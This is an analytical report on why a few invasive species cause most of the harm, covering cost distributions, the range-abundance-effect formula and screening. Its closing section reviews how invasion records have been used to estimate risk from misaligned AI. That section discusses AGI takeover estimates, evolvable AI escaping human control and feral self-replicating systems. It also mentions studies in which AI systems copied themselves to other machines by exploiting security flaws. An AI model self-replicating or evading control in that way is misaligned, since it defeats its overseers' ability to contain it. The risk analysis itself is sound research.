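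α ≈ k / [ln(x₁ / xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂ / xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ / xₖ₊₁)]

Here x₁ is the cost of the most costly species, x₂ that of the second, and so on. The formula gives an α of about 1.3 for the ten most costly species in the list from Soto and colleagues, and about 0.9 for the 15 most costly. Including five more species therefore changes the mean from finite to infinite. The standard errors are roughly 0.4 and 0.2, so neither estimate rules out an α on the other side of 1.

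Neither of the two standard curves closely matches all 162 species. A Pareto curve with an α of 1.09 correctly gives the top ten 80% of the total, but it gives the cheapest half about 5%, when the actual share is 0.06%. A lognormal curve with a σ of 3.2 is about right for the cheapest half but gives the top ten about 95%. The mismatch doesn't rule out either curve, because small samples from either one can differ a good deal from these shares. A mixture, with a Pareto tail attached to some other curve, is also possible.

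The problem was worse for Aukema and colleagues, who had counts in three damage classes for each group. The shares in the three classes must add up to 100%, so only two of them are independent. A curve with two adjustable parameters, such as the lognormal or the Weibull, can usually match both. The counts therefore provided little evidence about which family was right, and the preference for the power function may depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Averaging over the four families was sensible, but it can't add information about the tail.

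### Harmful species studied first

Cuthbert and colleagues found cost estimates for only 42 of 520 invasive species in the United Kingdom. Researchers had published significantly more on those 42 than on the rest, and among the 42, species with more publications tended to have higher costs. Estimates are missing even for many species in well-known groups such as rodents. In *Economic costs of invasive rodents worldwide*, only 15 of at least 49 species have a cost that passes the filter.

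If the species missing because of this bias cost little, costs are more concentrated than they look, since the four costliest British species are about 10% of those with estimates but under 1% of all 520. If many of the missing species are moderately costly, costs are less concentrated. Cuthbert and colleagues think it more likely that a lot of cost is missing, because people already spend money controlling many of the species without estimates.

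Uneven study effort could also exaggerate the differences among species that do have estimates. If economists estimated the cost of a well-known pest in 20 countries and of an obscure one in a single district, the totals would differ even if the two pests did equal damage. The projections by Soto and colleagues, which fill in estimates for missing countries, give some idea of how much this matters.

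| Share of the total cost of the 162 species | Recorded costs | With projected costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two costliest species | 51% | 13% |
| Ten costliest species | 80% | 46% |

The order changes too. The European rabbit comes first with 7% of the total, just ahead of the cat.

The projections probably make costs look too even across species, because a model based largely on the size of a country's economy and farmland tends to pull estimates for unusual species towards the average. The house sparrow's cost, for instance, rises from a recorded $0.2 million to a projected $11.4 billion, which is hard to believe. The true concentration for these species probably lies between the two columns.

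### A ceiling on damage

No invasive species can do unlimited damage. The emerald ash borer can't kill more ash trees than there are, and a crop pest can't destroy more than the whole harvest. Costs may follow a Pareto curve up to some ceiling, but none can exceed it, so the mean cost per species is finite even if the curve's mean is infinite.

A ceiling on losses makes the mean finite but may not make it any easier to estimate. For a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million with an α of 1.3, raising the ceiling from $10 billion to $1 trillion only raises the mean from $4.1 million to $4.3 million. If α is 0.9, the same change raises the mean from $14 million to $27 million. Half of the expected loss then depends on where the ceiling is, which can't be estimated from the costs of ordinary species.

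Foresters can use a beetle's biology to estimate the number and value of the trees it could kill, which gives an upper limit on the damage without fitting a curve. If nobody has identified the species yet, nobody can list what it would harm, so the limit has to be much looser.

### Comparing the curves

A formal comparison of the Pareto and lognormal curves would need a consistently estimated cost for each species and a test of which curve fits the largest values better. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) made this kind of comparison for IT projects. It used Vuong's test, which compares how well two curves fit the same data, and found that a power law fitted large overruns clearly better than a lognormal. The most extreme overruns were even larger than the fitted power law predicted.

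No one appears to have published such a test on the costs of individual invasive species. The closest work is Aukema and colleagues' comparison of four families, which uses three damage classes.

The concentration of recorded costs doesn't depend on a test like that, or on the two most extreme species. Without the cat and the black rat, the next ten species on the list from Soto and colleagues would still account for 68% of the remaining costs. The gap between the median and the mean is also clear from the raw figures. However, the value of α and anything researchers calculate from it do depend on the test and on those two species.

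*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns that a curve may fit its data reasonably well while quantities derived from it match reality much less closely. The 66% and 22% shares for the top 1% of species are correct for Pareto curves with those exponents, but nobody has shown that either exponent describes invasive species.

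## Why a few invaders do most of the harm

The harm an alien species does depends on how large an area it occupies, how common it is there and how much damage each individual does. These factors multiply, so a species fairly high on all three can do far more harm than a typical one. All three depend on the place as well as the species, so the worst invaders are hard to identify before they arrive.

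### Range, abundance and effect per individual

Parker and colleagues proposed the standard formula for this in 1999. Ricciardi, Hoopes and colleagues (2013), in *Progress toward understanding the ecological impacts of nonnative species*, give it as:

I = R × A × E

Here I is the overall impact, R is the area the species occupies in its new range, A is its abundance (the number or weight of organisms per unit of area), and E is the effect of each individual.

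Suppose an alien predator occupies 100 square kilometres, with 20 animals in each, and every animal eats two native lizards a year. Together they eat 100 × 20 × 2 = 4,000 lizards a year. A second predator has five times the range, density and appetite, so it eats 500 × 100 × 10 = 500,000. It does 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the harm because the three factors multiply.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

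log I = log R + log A + log E

Impact tends towards a lognormal distribution because its logarithm is a sum, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Impact is the product of only three quantities, but each depends on others that also multiply. Abundance, for instance, depends on how many young the species produces and what fraction of them survive.

A small example shows how uneven the result can be. Suppose each factor can be low, medium or high, each level is five times the one below, and there is one species for each of the 27 combinations.

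| Impact (lowest = 1) | Number of species | Share of total impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 25 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 125 | 7 | 3% |
| 625 | 6 | 13% |
| 3,125 | 3 | 31% |
| 15,625 | 1 | 52% |

One of the 27 species does more than half of the harm, and the top four do 84%. The mean impact is almost nine times the median. The worst species is the only one that combines a large range, high abundance and a strong effect per individual. None of these traits is unusual on its own, since each occurs in nine of the species.

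Real factors are not independent. The US National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) notes that species with large ranges also tend to be more abundant locally. If range and abundance always matched in the example, only nine combinations would remain, and the mean would be 18 times the median instead of nine times. A negative correlation between two factors would spread harm more evenly across species.

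Ricciardi and colleagues compare the frequencies of large and small impacts with those of large and small earthquakes. Earthquake energies follow a Pareto curve more closely than a lognormal one. So multiplying factors together helps explain why harm is so uneven, but it doesn't show which curve describes the most extreme cases.

### What the formula leaves open

Researchers have to define E for one kind of effect at a time, and their choice can determine whether an invasion looks severe. The chestnut blight fungus spread over 90 million hectares of the eastern United States in less than 50 years and destroyed virtually every American chestnut. But oaks and hickories replaced the chestnuts in the canopy, and the National Research Council reports few notable changes in productivity or water flow in some of these forests. The fungus is therefore among the worst invaders known if E measures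 harm to chestnuts, but its effect may be very small if E measures changes in forest productivity.

Data on the effect of each individual (E) are scarce, so researchers often judge impact from range and abundance alone, which can be misleading. Ricciardi and colleagues name the dandelion and a freshwater jellyfish (*Craspedacusta sowerbyi*) as widespread, abundant aliens that don't necessarily disrupt ecosystems. An Asian clam and the Atlantic salmon, they note, can have strong local effects even where they are sparse. They find little correlation between how readily a species establishes or spreads and how much harm it does. Lists of species called "invasive" only because they have spread are therefore a poor guide to severity.

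The formula also has no term for invaders that help one another. Roy and colleagues describe how yellow crazy ants on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, caused a decline in the native red crabs, and the giant African land snail then multiplied. Some of the snail's impact there is due to the ant, and a calculation for either species alone would leave out this connection.

### How harm changes with abundance

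According to the formula, an invader that becomes twice as common does twice as much harm. Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*, using 1,258 case studies from 201 papers. They included a study only if it covered at least four levels of the invader's abundance and the invader was the stated or likely cause of any change in native wildlife.

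They rescaled the data so that the highest value in each study was 1, and then fitted a curve to each study:

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

Here x is the invader's abundance and y is the native response, such as the number of native fish. If β₂ is zero, the line is straight. If β₁ is negative and β₂ is positive, native wildlife declines steeply at first and then more slowly as the invader becomes more abundant.

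The table shows the average decline as the invader goes from rare to abundant. "Communities" covers measures of several native species together, such as the number of species.

| Invader's place in the food chain | Native populations | Native communities | Shape of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the natives (it eats them) | 44% | 52% | Steepest while the invader is rare |
| Level with the natives (it competes with them) | 20% | 28% | Curved for populations, straight for communities |
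| Below the natives | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | None |

Invaders that eat native species do about twice as much damage as those that compete with them, and they do much of it well before they reach peak abundance. For native populations that invaders eat, the average β₁ is −0.44 and the average β₂ is 0.48. If x is measured from the midpoint of the abundance scale, an invader causes 37% of its peak decline at a fifth of its peak abundance, and 77% at half. If the decline were proportional to abundance, these figures would be 20% and 50%. The percentages are approximate because Bradley and colleagues measured x from the average abundance in each study, not the midpoint.

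The curve probably flattens because the surviving natives are harder to reach. They may live in refuges or have adapted to the predator, and new individuals may arrive from elsewhere to replace those it eats. Each additional predator does less harm than the one before, so E falls as A rises. On this curve, five times the abundance means only 2.7 times the harm, so sparse and dense populations of the same predator differ less in harm than in abundance. A predator can therefore do severe damage without becoming common.

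Controlling predators is less effective for the same reason. If natives recovered along the same curve, halving a predator population at its peak would undo only 23% of the decline. Bradley and colleagues conclude that eradicating alien predators helps native species much more than reducing their numbers. The effect of competing plants follows a straight line, so any reduction should bring a proportional benefit.

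Some measures also show harm sooner than others. Across all the invaders, evenness (how equally individuals are divided among species) fell by about 30%, but the number of native species fell by only 11%. That number also seemed to fall slowly at first and faster once the invader was abundant, although the evidence was borderline. Native species usually become scarce long before they disappear, so a study that counts only local extinctions will miss most of the early harm.

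These averages come from published studies, which probably leave out many harmless invaders, and most of the data are from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They also contradict an earlier review by Ricciardi and colleagues, which found no clear effect of an invader's place in the food chain. The newer analysis is stronger evidence because it measured responses across a range of invader abundances, rather than only comparing sites with and without the invader.

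### The same species in different places

The sea walnut contributed to the collapse of anchovy in the Black Sea but not in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea, so the collapse must have depended on more than which species invaded.

The difference in harm between the Baltic and the Black Sea could come from conditions in each sea, from the animals' ancestry or from both. According to the *Mnemiopsis leidyi* entry in AquaNIS, a database of aquatic alien species, the Baltic invasion came from northern America and the Black Sea invasion from southern America. The entry nevertheless gives a single answer, "yes", to whether the species has a known economic impact. It cites the collapse of plankton-eating fish stocks, based partly on a study of the Caspian Sea. A reader would therefore learn little from the entry about the risk to Baltic fisheries.

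Ricciardi and colleagues describe several reasons why the same species can do different amounts of harm. Local conditions affect how well it grows and competes, and can even turn a harmful effect into a beneficial one. Earlier invaders may have eliminated the most sensitive native species, leaving a hardier community that a similar newcomer hardly affects. Harm typically builds up quickly as a new population grows, but it often levels off or fades later, for instance when native predators learn to eat the invader.

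How well a country is governed may also affect how much harm invaders do. Bacher, Pysek and Seebens (2026) calculated the average severity of recorded impacts in each country in *Invasive species’ environmental impacts are more severe in the Global South*. Severity was higher in the Global South, even though the Global North had more than twice as many reports. The main drivers were weak governance and limited capacity to manage invasions. Emerging economies with fast growth and poor governance were especially vulnerable.

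This fits the formula, because a country that finds an invader early and removes it limits both its range and its abundance. But the average may partly reflect how researchers choose what to report. Where few researchers study invasions, they may write up mainly the dramatic cases, which would raise the average severity even if invaders did no more harm there than elsewhere. The study still helps correct maps that count invasive species and so put the greatest harm in rich countries, where more people look for them.

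### Counting populations instead of species

In *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024) argue that ecologists should assess each population separately, because "no species is invasive everywhere". They define "invasive" by spread, partly because harm is harder and more expensive to demonstrate, so their evidence bears on harm only indirectly.

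One study used records of invertebrates in European rivers from 1968 to 2020, focusing on the six most common alien species, including the zebra mussel and the New Zealand mud snail. Of 228 trends in local abundance, 12 rose significantly, eight fell significantly and 208 showed no significant change. Trends could also differ between populations of the same species. Among French populations of the killer shrimp, a small crustacean, about 85% of the variation in trends reflected real differences rather than chance, whereas in Germany and Hungary none of it did.

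The trends weakly support the general argument. At the usual 5% significance level, about 11 of 228 trends would look significant even if no population were changing. Some of the series covered only five consecutive years, which is often too short to detect a real change. A flat trend also doesn't mean that a population is harmless, since a mussel that filled a river decades ago may be stable but still destructive.

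The case of the sea walnut is more persuasive, because it concerns harm directly. If one population in four is harmful, it seems natural to expect that counting populations would lower the share that do harm. But the effect on the share depends on how many populations each species has:

Share of populations that do harm = h × f × (k₁ / k₂)

Here h is the share of species that do harm somewhere, f is the fraction of those species' populations that do harm, k₁ is the average number of populations those species have, and k₂ is the average number for all species.

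The share of populations that do harm can be lower or higher than the share of species that do harm somewhere. Suppose that ten of 100 alien species do harm somewhere, and that each of the ten has eight populations while each of the other 90 has two, for a total of 260. If the ten species do harm in a quarter of their populations, 20 of the 260 populations are harmful, or 8%, which is slightly below the 10% of species. If they do harm in half of their populations, the share is 15%. Harmful species probably do have more populations than average, because each additional place is another chance to do harm and another chance for somebody to notice.

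We can't estimate f from the IPBES counts, because they seldom include populations that do no harm. The closest evidence is for plants. In Pfadenhauer and Bradley's data, the harmful share of plants was lower within countries (17%) than within continents (25%), so f is probably below 1 for plants.

The gap between the share of species that cause harm and the share of populations that do could be much wider for severe harm. About 0.6% of established alien species have caused a documented local extinction. If those species had three times as many populations as the average species, and a tenth of those populations had caused a local extinction, the share of all populations that had caused one would be 0.6% × 3 × 0.1 = 0.18%, or about one in 560. The three and the tenth are guesses, but a species counts toward the 0.6% even if only one of its populations caused an extinction. The brown treesnake,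 for example, has eliminated birds on one island.

The result also depends on how ecologists divide populations. Haubrock and colleagues use "population" to mean a group that breeds locally within a defined area, but an ecologist could treat the sea walnuts of the Black Sea as one population or several. Assessing each population separately is also expensive, and they accept that assessing whole species is easier and still useful for deciding which species to keep out. But someone who wants to know what one new population is likely to do needs to know what share of populations cause major harm.

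### Identifying the worst invaders beforehand

Nobody can yet reliably predict which invaders will do the most damage. Roy and colleagues conclude that the factors behind the greatest impacts on nature "are not well understood".

The best available guide to a species' impact is what it has done elsewhere. Kumschick, Gaertner and colleagues (2015), in *Ecological Impacts of Alien Species*, call a well-documented history of impact the most reliable predictor, although local conditions can still cause surprises. According to Ricciardi and colleagues, a good record from many places can often predict the type and direction of an impact, but usually not its size. Biologists might have predicted from the sea walnut's record in the Black Sea that it would eat zooplankton in the Baltic, but not whether the local fish stocks would collapse.

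A history can also go out of date, because both invaders and natives evolve. The National Research Council describes a parasitic wasp brought to the United States to control alfalfa weevils. In one species of weevil, the immune system at first destroyed 35% to 40% of the wasp's eggs, but 15 years later it destroyed only 5%. This change was welcome, but a harmful parasite could become more damaging in the same way.

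For a species that has never invaded anywhere, assessors have to rely on weaker clues. One is whether a close relative is a known invader, but Kumschick and colleagues report that this is not a consistent predictor in fresh water, and that researchers have rarely tested it elsewhere. Traits help somewhat. High fecundity predicts which freshwater molluscs become pests, and alien species that can live in many habitats may do more harm. But these patterns come from species whose harm is already known, and when Kumschick and colleagues wrote, no one had properly tested whether the patterns hold for new invaders. Traits have been more useful for predicting which species will establish and spread.

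A more promising clue is whether the invader does something that no native species does. Kumschick and colleagues cite predatory mammals on islands that had none, and grasses that change how often the land burns. Because this depends on both the invader and the place, it can't be used to make a single worldwide list of dangerous species.

The most severe harm can also involve a threshold beyond which an ecosystem shifts to a new state and stays there. A slightly larger population of the invader could then cause a permanent change rather than a minor nuisance. Kumschick and colleagues suggest prioritizing species that could cause such shifts, but acknowledge that it is hard to predict which ones will.

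Screening tools are designed to combine many of these clues. Haubrock and colleagues used 55 questions to score their six river species in various European countries. Of the 20 combinations of species and country, 19 were rated high risk and one medium. High scores are unsurprising for six of the most common alien species in European rivers, but they don't help a manager decide which population to tackle first.

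Even a much better tool would raise many false alarms, because severe harm is rare. Suppose six of 1,000 established species will cause a local extinction, in line with the 0.6% on record. A test that flags 90% of the dangerous species and 10% of the others would flag about five of the six, along with 99 of the remaining 994. Only about one in 20 flagged species would be dangerous. A border agency could still use the test to concentrate on about 105 species instead of 1,000, but most of the species it kept out would never have caused an extinction.

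## How invasion records have been used to estimate AI risk

Several writers have compared misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) to an invasive species. Only one of the works below uses invasion records to estimate a probability of harm. The others borrow models from ecology, or use invasions to identify dangerous traits or as examples.

To estimate a probability, forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the event they are predicting. They find how often the outcome occurred in those cases, which is called the base rate, and then adjust it for how the new case differs. AI has no obvious reference class, so the estimate depends largely on which past cases forecasters choose.

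### Invasive mammals as a reference class

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) draws on six reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI more capable than people across most tasks. Freitas-Groff uses them to estimate the chance that AGI would make humanity extinct and the share of humanity's resources that it would control. The classes include earlier inventions, product recalls and known extinction threats such as asteroids, but the arrival of a new and unusually capable species gets the most weight. Across all six, the estimated chance of human extinction by 2070 ranges from 0.01% to about 17%, with averages of roughly 0.03% to 4%.

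The class of capable species covers humans, great apes, primates in general and invasive mammals. Freitas-Groff includes invasive mammals partly because they suddenly bring capabilities that the local wildlife has never faced. A rat can do this on an island without being cleverer than everything else there. The other reason is that stories about AI risk often portray AGI as something like an invader.

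Rats and cats do harm through predation and disease, which seem irrelevant to AGI. Freitas-Groff argues that both are cases of a more general pattern, in which a newcomer expands into an ecosystem and uses it without regard to its neighbours.

The class contains 17 estimates of the share of other species lost, nine of which are in the table. "Megafauna" means very large animals, such as mammoths.

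| Species at risk | Estimated share lost |
|---|---|
| Megafauna genera, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Megafauna species, after humans arrived | 50% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% |
| Megafauna species, averaged over eight great apes | 6.3% |
| Megafauna species, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Bird species, per mammal predator introduced | 0.58% |
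| Bird species, per mammal herbivore introduced | 0% |
| Species eventually lost, per invasive mammal | 0.31% |

The fifth and sixth rows divide the 50% loss by the number of great ape or primate species because, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, humans are the only primate to have driven other species extinct. The 6.3% is therefore the expected loss from a great ape species picked at random.

Only the last three rows come from invasions. The bird figures are from a 2004 study of islands by Blackburn and colleagues, and the 0.31% combines a projection of future extinctions with the 2016 study by Doherty and colleagues. Rats and cats, which are linked to more extinctions than any other alien species, are mammals, so a similar calculation for all alien animals would presumably give lower figures.

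### Species lost per invader

The 0.58% is the share of native species lost per invader. Its similarity to the 0.6% of established alien species that have caused a documented local extinction is a coincidence.

Suppose that 100 islands each have 50 native bird species, and that one alien predator reaches each island. If a single predator eliminates 29 of its island's birds and the other 99 predators eliminate none, the average loss is 29 out of 5,000, or 0.58%. If 29 predators eliminate one bird species each, the average loss is also 0.58%. But the share of predators that cause an extinction is 1% in the first case and 29% in the second. In general:

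Average share of natives lost per invader = q × s

Freitas-Groff's figure gives only the product of two quantities: the share of invaders that eliminate at least one native species, and the average share of native species that those invaders eliminate. The product is 0.58% if 1% of invaders eliminate an average of 58% of native species, but also if 29% of invaders eliminate an average of 2%. The figure therefore can't show whether severe invaders are rare.

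The product is the more natural measure for human extinction, because humanity is one species and Freitas-Groff wants to know how likely any one native species is to disappear when a capable newcomer arrives. Using the average this way treats humanity as a typical native species.

This measure doesn't count lesser harm. A predator that halved every bird population on an island without eliminating any would score zero. Freitas-Groff's other measure, the share of resources that a newcomer controls, could have captured some of that harm, but all of its estimates for species are based on humans.

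The bird figure is also a risk per predator introduced. If ten predators reached an island and each independently added 0.58%, a given bird species would face a total risk of 5.7%. Freitas-Groff treats the arrival of AGI as a single event and so uses the figure once.

### How one set of figures gives both 6.7% and 0.5%

Freitas-Groff combines the 17 estimates in two ways. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by their number. The geometric mean works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

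Mean odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Three of the table's rows are 50%, 0.58% and 0.31%, and their arithmetic mean is 17%. The geometric mean of their odds (1, 0.0059 and 0.0031) is the cube root of the product, about 0.026, which converts to a probability of 2.6%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest value, while the geometric mean gives small values much more influence. A single zero would make the product zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value, which appears to be about 0.035% for the herbivores.

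Freitas-Groff aims to weight the estimates equally by default, gives less weight to those that largely repeat one another, and occasionally departs from this rule where the case for a particular estimate seems strong. The weights change the averages for this class only slightly. With equal weights, the 17 estimates have an arithmetic mean of 11.9% and a geometric mean of 1.8%, compared with 11.0% and 1.9% with Freitas-Groff's weights.

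Those figures cover the whole lifetime of the new species. To estimate the risk over fifty years, Freitas-Groff has to assume how fast AGI would act, and considers two speeds. In the first case, AGI acts as slowly as a biological species. The estimates based on humans then count as zero, because humans took far longer than fifty years to eliminate the megafauna. For invasive mammals, Freitas-Groff assumes that they have caused extinctions at a constant rate for 200 years, so they would do a quarter of their damage in fifty.

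The second clock measures time in computations instead of years. Ajeya Cotra's report *Biological Anchors* forecasts when developers will build transformative AI and how much computation that will take. Freitas-Groff uses these forecasts to estimate how soon AI would match all the computation that human brains had performed by the time of the extinctions. On this clock, every estimate has its full effect within fifty years.

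The document's summary puts the result at 6.7% with the arithmetic mean and 0.5% with the geometric mean. The body gives 8.2% and 0.9% for the same measure, perhaps because Freitas-Groff revised the spreadsheet without updating both. In each version, the fifty-year arithmetic mean is three-quarters of the lifetime one, which suggests that the faster timescale has about three-quarters of the weight.

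The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means depends on what the 17 estimates represent. If each is a different possible answer, weighted by the chance that it is the right comparison for AGI, the arithmetic mean gives the overall probability. The geometric mean makes more sense if they are all noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as several forecasters' answers to one question. The megafauna and island bird estimates look more like different possible answers, which favours the arithmetic mean, but the result then depends heavily on the weight given to the megafauna.

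With equal weights, the four undivided human estimates (67%, 50%, 34% and 16%) make up 82% of the arithmetic total, and the three invasion estimates make up 0.4%. Dropping the invasion estimates would raise the lifetime means from 11.9% to 14.4% and from 1.8% to 3.0%, while using only the invasion estimates would give an arithmetic mean of 0.3%. So the 6.7% comes almost entirely from what humans did to other mammals, and including the invasion record lowers it slightly. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that the more readers rely on humanity's effect on other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

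Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AGI, and calls the document "a rough, non-academic exercise" that readers should adjust with their own judgement. The estimates from species could be too low, because AGI might be far more intelligent than any animal in absolute terms, or too high, because people design AGI. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking they are too low.

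### Steinhardt's study of catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, asks in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones extinct. He thinks a base rate for this would help forecast AI risk, but he leaves the question open and doesn't calculate one. His base rates come from human catastrophes, and he uses invasive species to help explain what kinds of things cause them.

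Steinhardt compiled wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters from lists on Wikipedia. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. Eleven of those have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt estimates the rate for catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the population at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

The 0.2% is an extrapolation. Steinhardt noticed that catastrophes ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, which fits a Pareto curve with an α of 1. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the study, has the full list of events. Only two had death rates above 10%, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, and both happened before 1500. Two events in about 2,000 years would be 0.1% a year, half the extrapolated rate, but two events are too few to show that the curve is wrong.

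These figures imply a severity term of 0.2/2, or one in ten, which is the chance that a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity given that it kills at least 1%. That term describes plagues, wars and famines, and the calculation uses no data on alien species.

Invasive species appear in the second half of the study, on extinctions. Using a 2010 chart of why species are endangered, Steinhardt counted about 360 species endangered by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species, 130 by overhunting and 40 by environmental causes such as pollution. Invaders account for about a third of the total. Most of the 250 are amphibians, and the count includes those endangered by the chytrid fungus. That third, like the 60% of extinctions to which alien species contributed, is a share of native species, not of invaders.

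Steinhardt also explains why most predators don't eliminate their prey. Prey evolve defences as predators improve, and a predator that runs short of food usually declines before its prey die out. A predator is likely to cause an extinction only if it reaches prey that haven't adapted to it and can live on something else while that prey disappears.

Megafauna extinctions fit this account. In Steinhardt's draft, sub-Saharan Africa, where large mammals evolved alongside humans, lost 5% of its megafauna species, while Australia, New Zealand and the neighbouring islands lost about two-thirds. Steinhardt gives the worldwide loss as 34% of "all mammals", but the draft's table covers only species of 10 kilograms or more, which excludes most rodents and bats. Freitas-Groff's table gives the same 34% with a more accurate label.

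Steinhardt concludes from the two sets of cases that catastrophes tend to come from very large natural events, coordinated groups of people, or self-copying organisms whose victims have no defences. AI could fall into the last two categories, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps learn to coordinate better than people do. As counterevidence, Steinhardt notes that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale.

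Steinhardt then expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years. This increase is a personal judgement, which Steinhardt leaves to a later post to justify. Invasive species are part of the case for worrying about AI at all, but the estimate isn't based on any measured rate of harm from them.

### Evolvable AI

A comparison between AI and invasive species reached the general press in April and May 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reported on a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). The headline puts the comparison in quotation marks, but nobody quoted in the article makes it. The scientists compare AI with bacteria that have become resistant to antibiotics and pests that have become immune to pesticides.

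In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without anyone choosing. They worry most about ecosystem scenarios. If people try to eliminate a population of self-copying systems and miss a few, the survivors will tend to be those best at escaping, just as incomplete treatment favours resistant bacteria.

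They also expect AI to evolve much faster than living things, because a system could pass on what it has learned instead of relying on chance mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, summarises their recommendation as centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

This argument does not use a rate of harm. Resistance shows why a population of evolving AI systems might be hard to remove, which could make the harm more severe by giving them longer to do damage. But established species are often impossible to remove too, and most have no record of harm.

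### Boudry's reply and the idea of feral AI

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares today's AI with domesticated animals, because companies and users decide which systems survive and mostly prefer obedient ones. He argues that AI would become dangerous in a Darwinian way only if it went feral, meaning it reproduced without human control.

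The two sides disagree about how much control people have now. Müller and colleagues note that anyone can copy and modify some models, and that many users with different aims decide which versions spread. They say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of separate breeders. Müller and colleagues add that farmers never bred animals for the ability to outwit them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

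Boudry also considers what would happen after AI escaped and established itself, which bears directly on severity. He accepts that some AI will probably go feral eventually and would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He treats the extinction of the megafauna as an exception, in which a technologically skilled species met large animals that had no comparable allies.

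Boudry's claim that parasites and predators "rarely" drive their hosts or prey extinct gives no number, and it covers all parasites and predators, most of which have lived with their hosts or prey for a very long time. By Steinhardt's reasoning, extinction is least likely in those cases and more likely with an invader, because its prey have had no time to adapt. Feral cats, goats and pigs are among the alien species linked to the most extinctions. They are only three of 37,000 established alien species, so Boudry's claim may be right for invaders too, but the comparison with ordinary predators doesn't establish that.

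Boudry published a shorter version in PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it in July 2026 in *Reply to Boudry*. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Precautions would then depend on the worst case rather than the rate of harm, so they would be the same whether one escaped system in ten or one in a million did severe harm.

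The new evidence cited is about whether AI can establish itself. In one study, AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and in another, they copied themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. If AI can do this outside a test, it is more likely to establish itself, but that doesn't imply that an established system would do more harm.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people give up, and he blames it for harmful opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He repeats that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, again without giving a count, and adds that viruses often become less lethal over time. The two sides agree on one policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

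### Thresholds, models and examples

A second letter in PNAS asks how a regulator would recognise evolvable AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- it can start new copies of itself;
- the copies inherit prompts, memories, code or other features;
- those features can change;
- something selects among the variants, such as market success or evading detection;
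- the system can act on its surroundings, for instance through a web browser or cloud computers.

Rana and Singh's checks resemble the questionnaires that ecologists use to screen alien species, except that the two researchers have no record of harmful and harmless AI lineages to draw on. The checks could show that a system can evolve, but they don't estimate how much harm it would do.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper listed among the research organisation RAND's publications, derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems, not from a measured share of alien species that do harm. Such models can describe how a newcomer grows and affects others without any count of past invasions.

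Invasions also appear in collections of historical precedents for AI takeover. One essay matches past events to 13 ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong, and lists invasive species alongside the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. Its examples are rabbits in Australia, the brown treesnake on Guam and rats on oceanic islands. They illustrate how a small founding group with a local advantage can transform an ecosystem, but the essay gives no rate of harm, and a rate can't be estimated from three invaders chosen for the damage they did.

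## What the share of severe invaders implies for the severity of AI harm

The share of invaders that do severe harm can inform only one part of an AI risk estimate. For a misaligned system that gets beyond its operators' control, the estimate has three parts:

Expected harm = P(system establishes itself) × P(harm passes a threshold | established) × average harm past the threshold

The formula leaves out harm below the threshold, but the omission matters little when a few extreme cases make up most of the total. Otherwise it follows the usual practice in safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Here the scenario is establishment, and the formula splits what follows into the chance of serious harm and the size of that harm.

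Writers use "severity" to mean both the chance of harm and the size of the harm. The share of established species that do harm is relevant to the chance, and the distribution of costs is relevant to the size.

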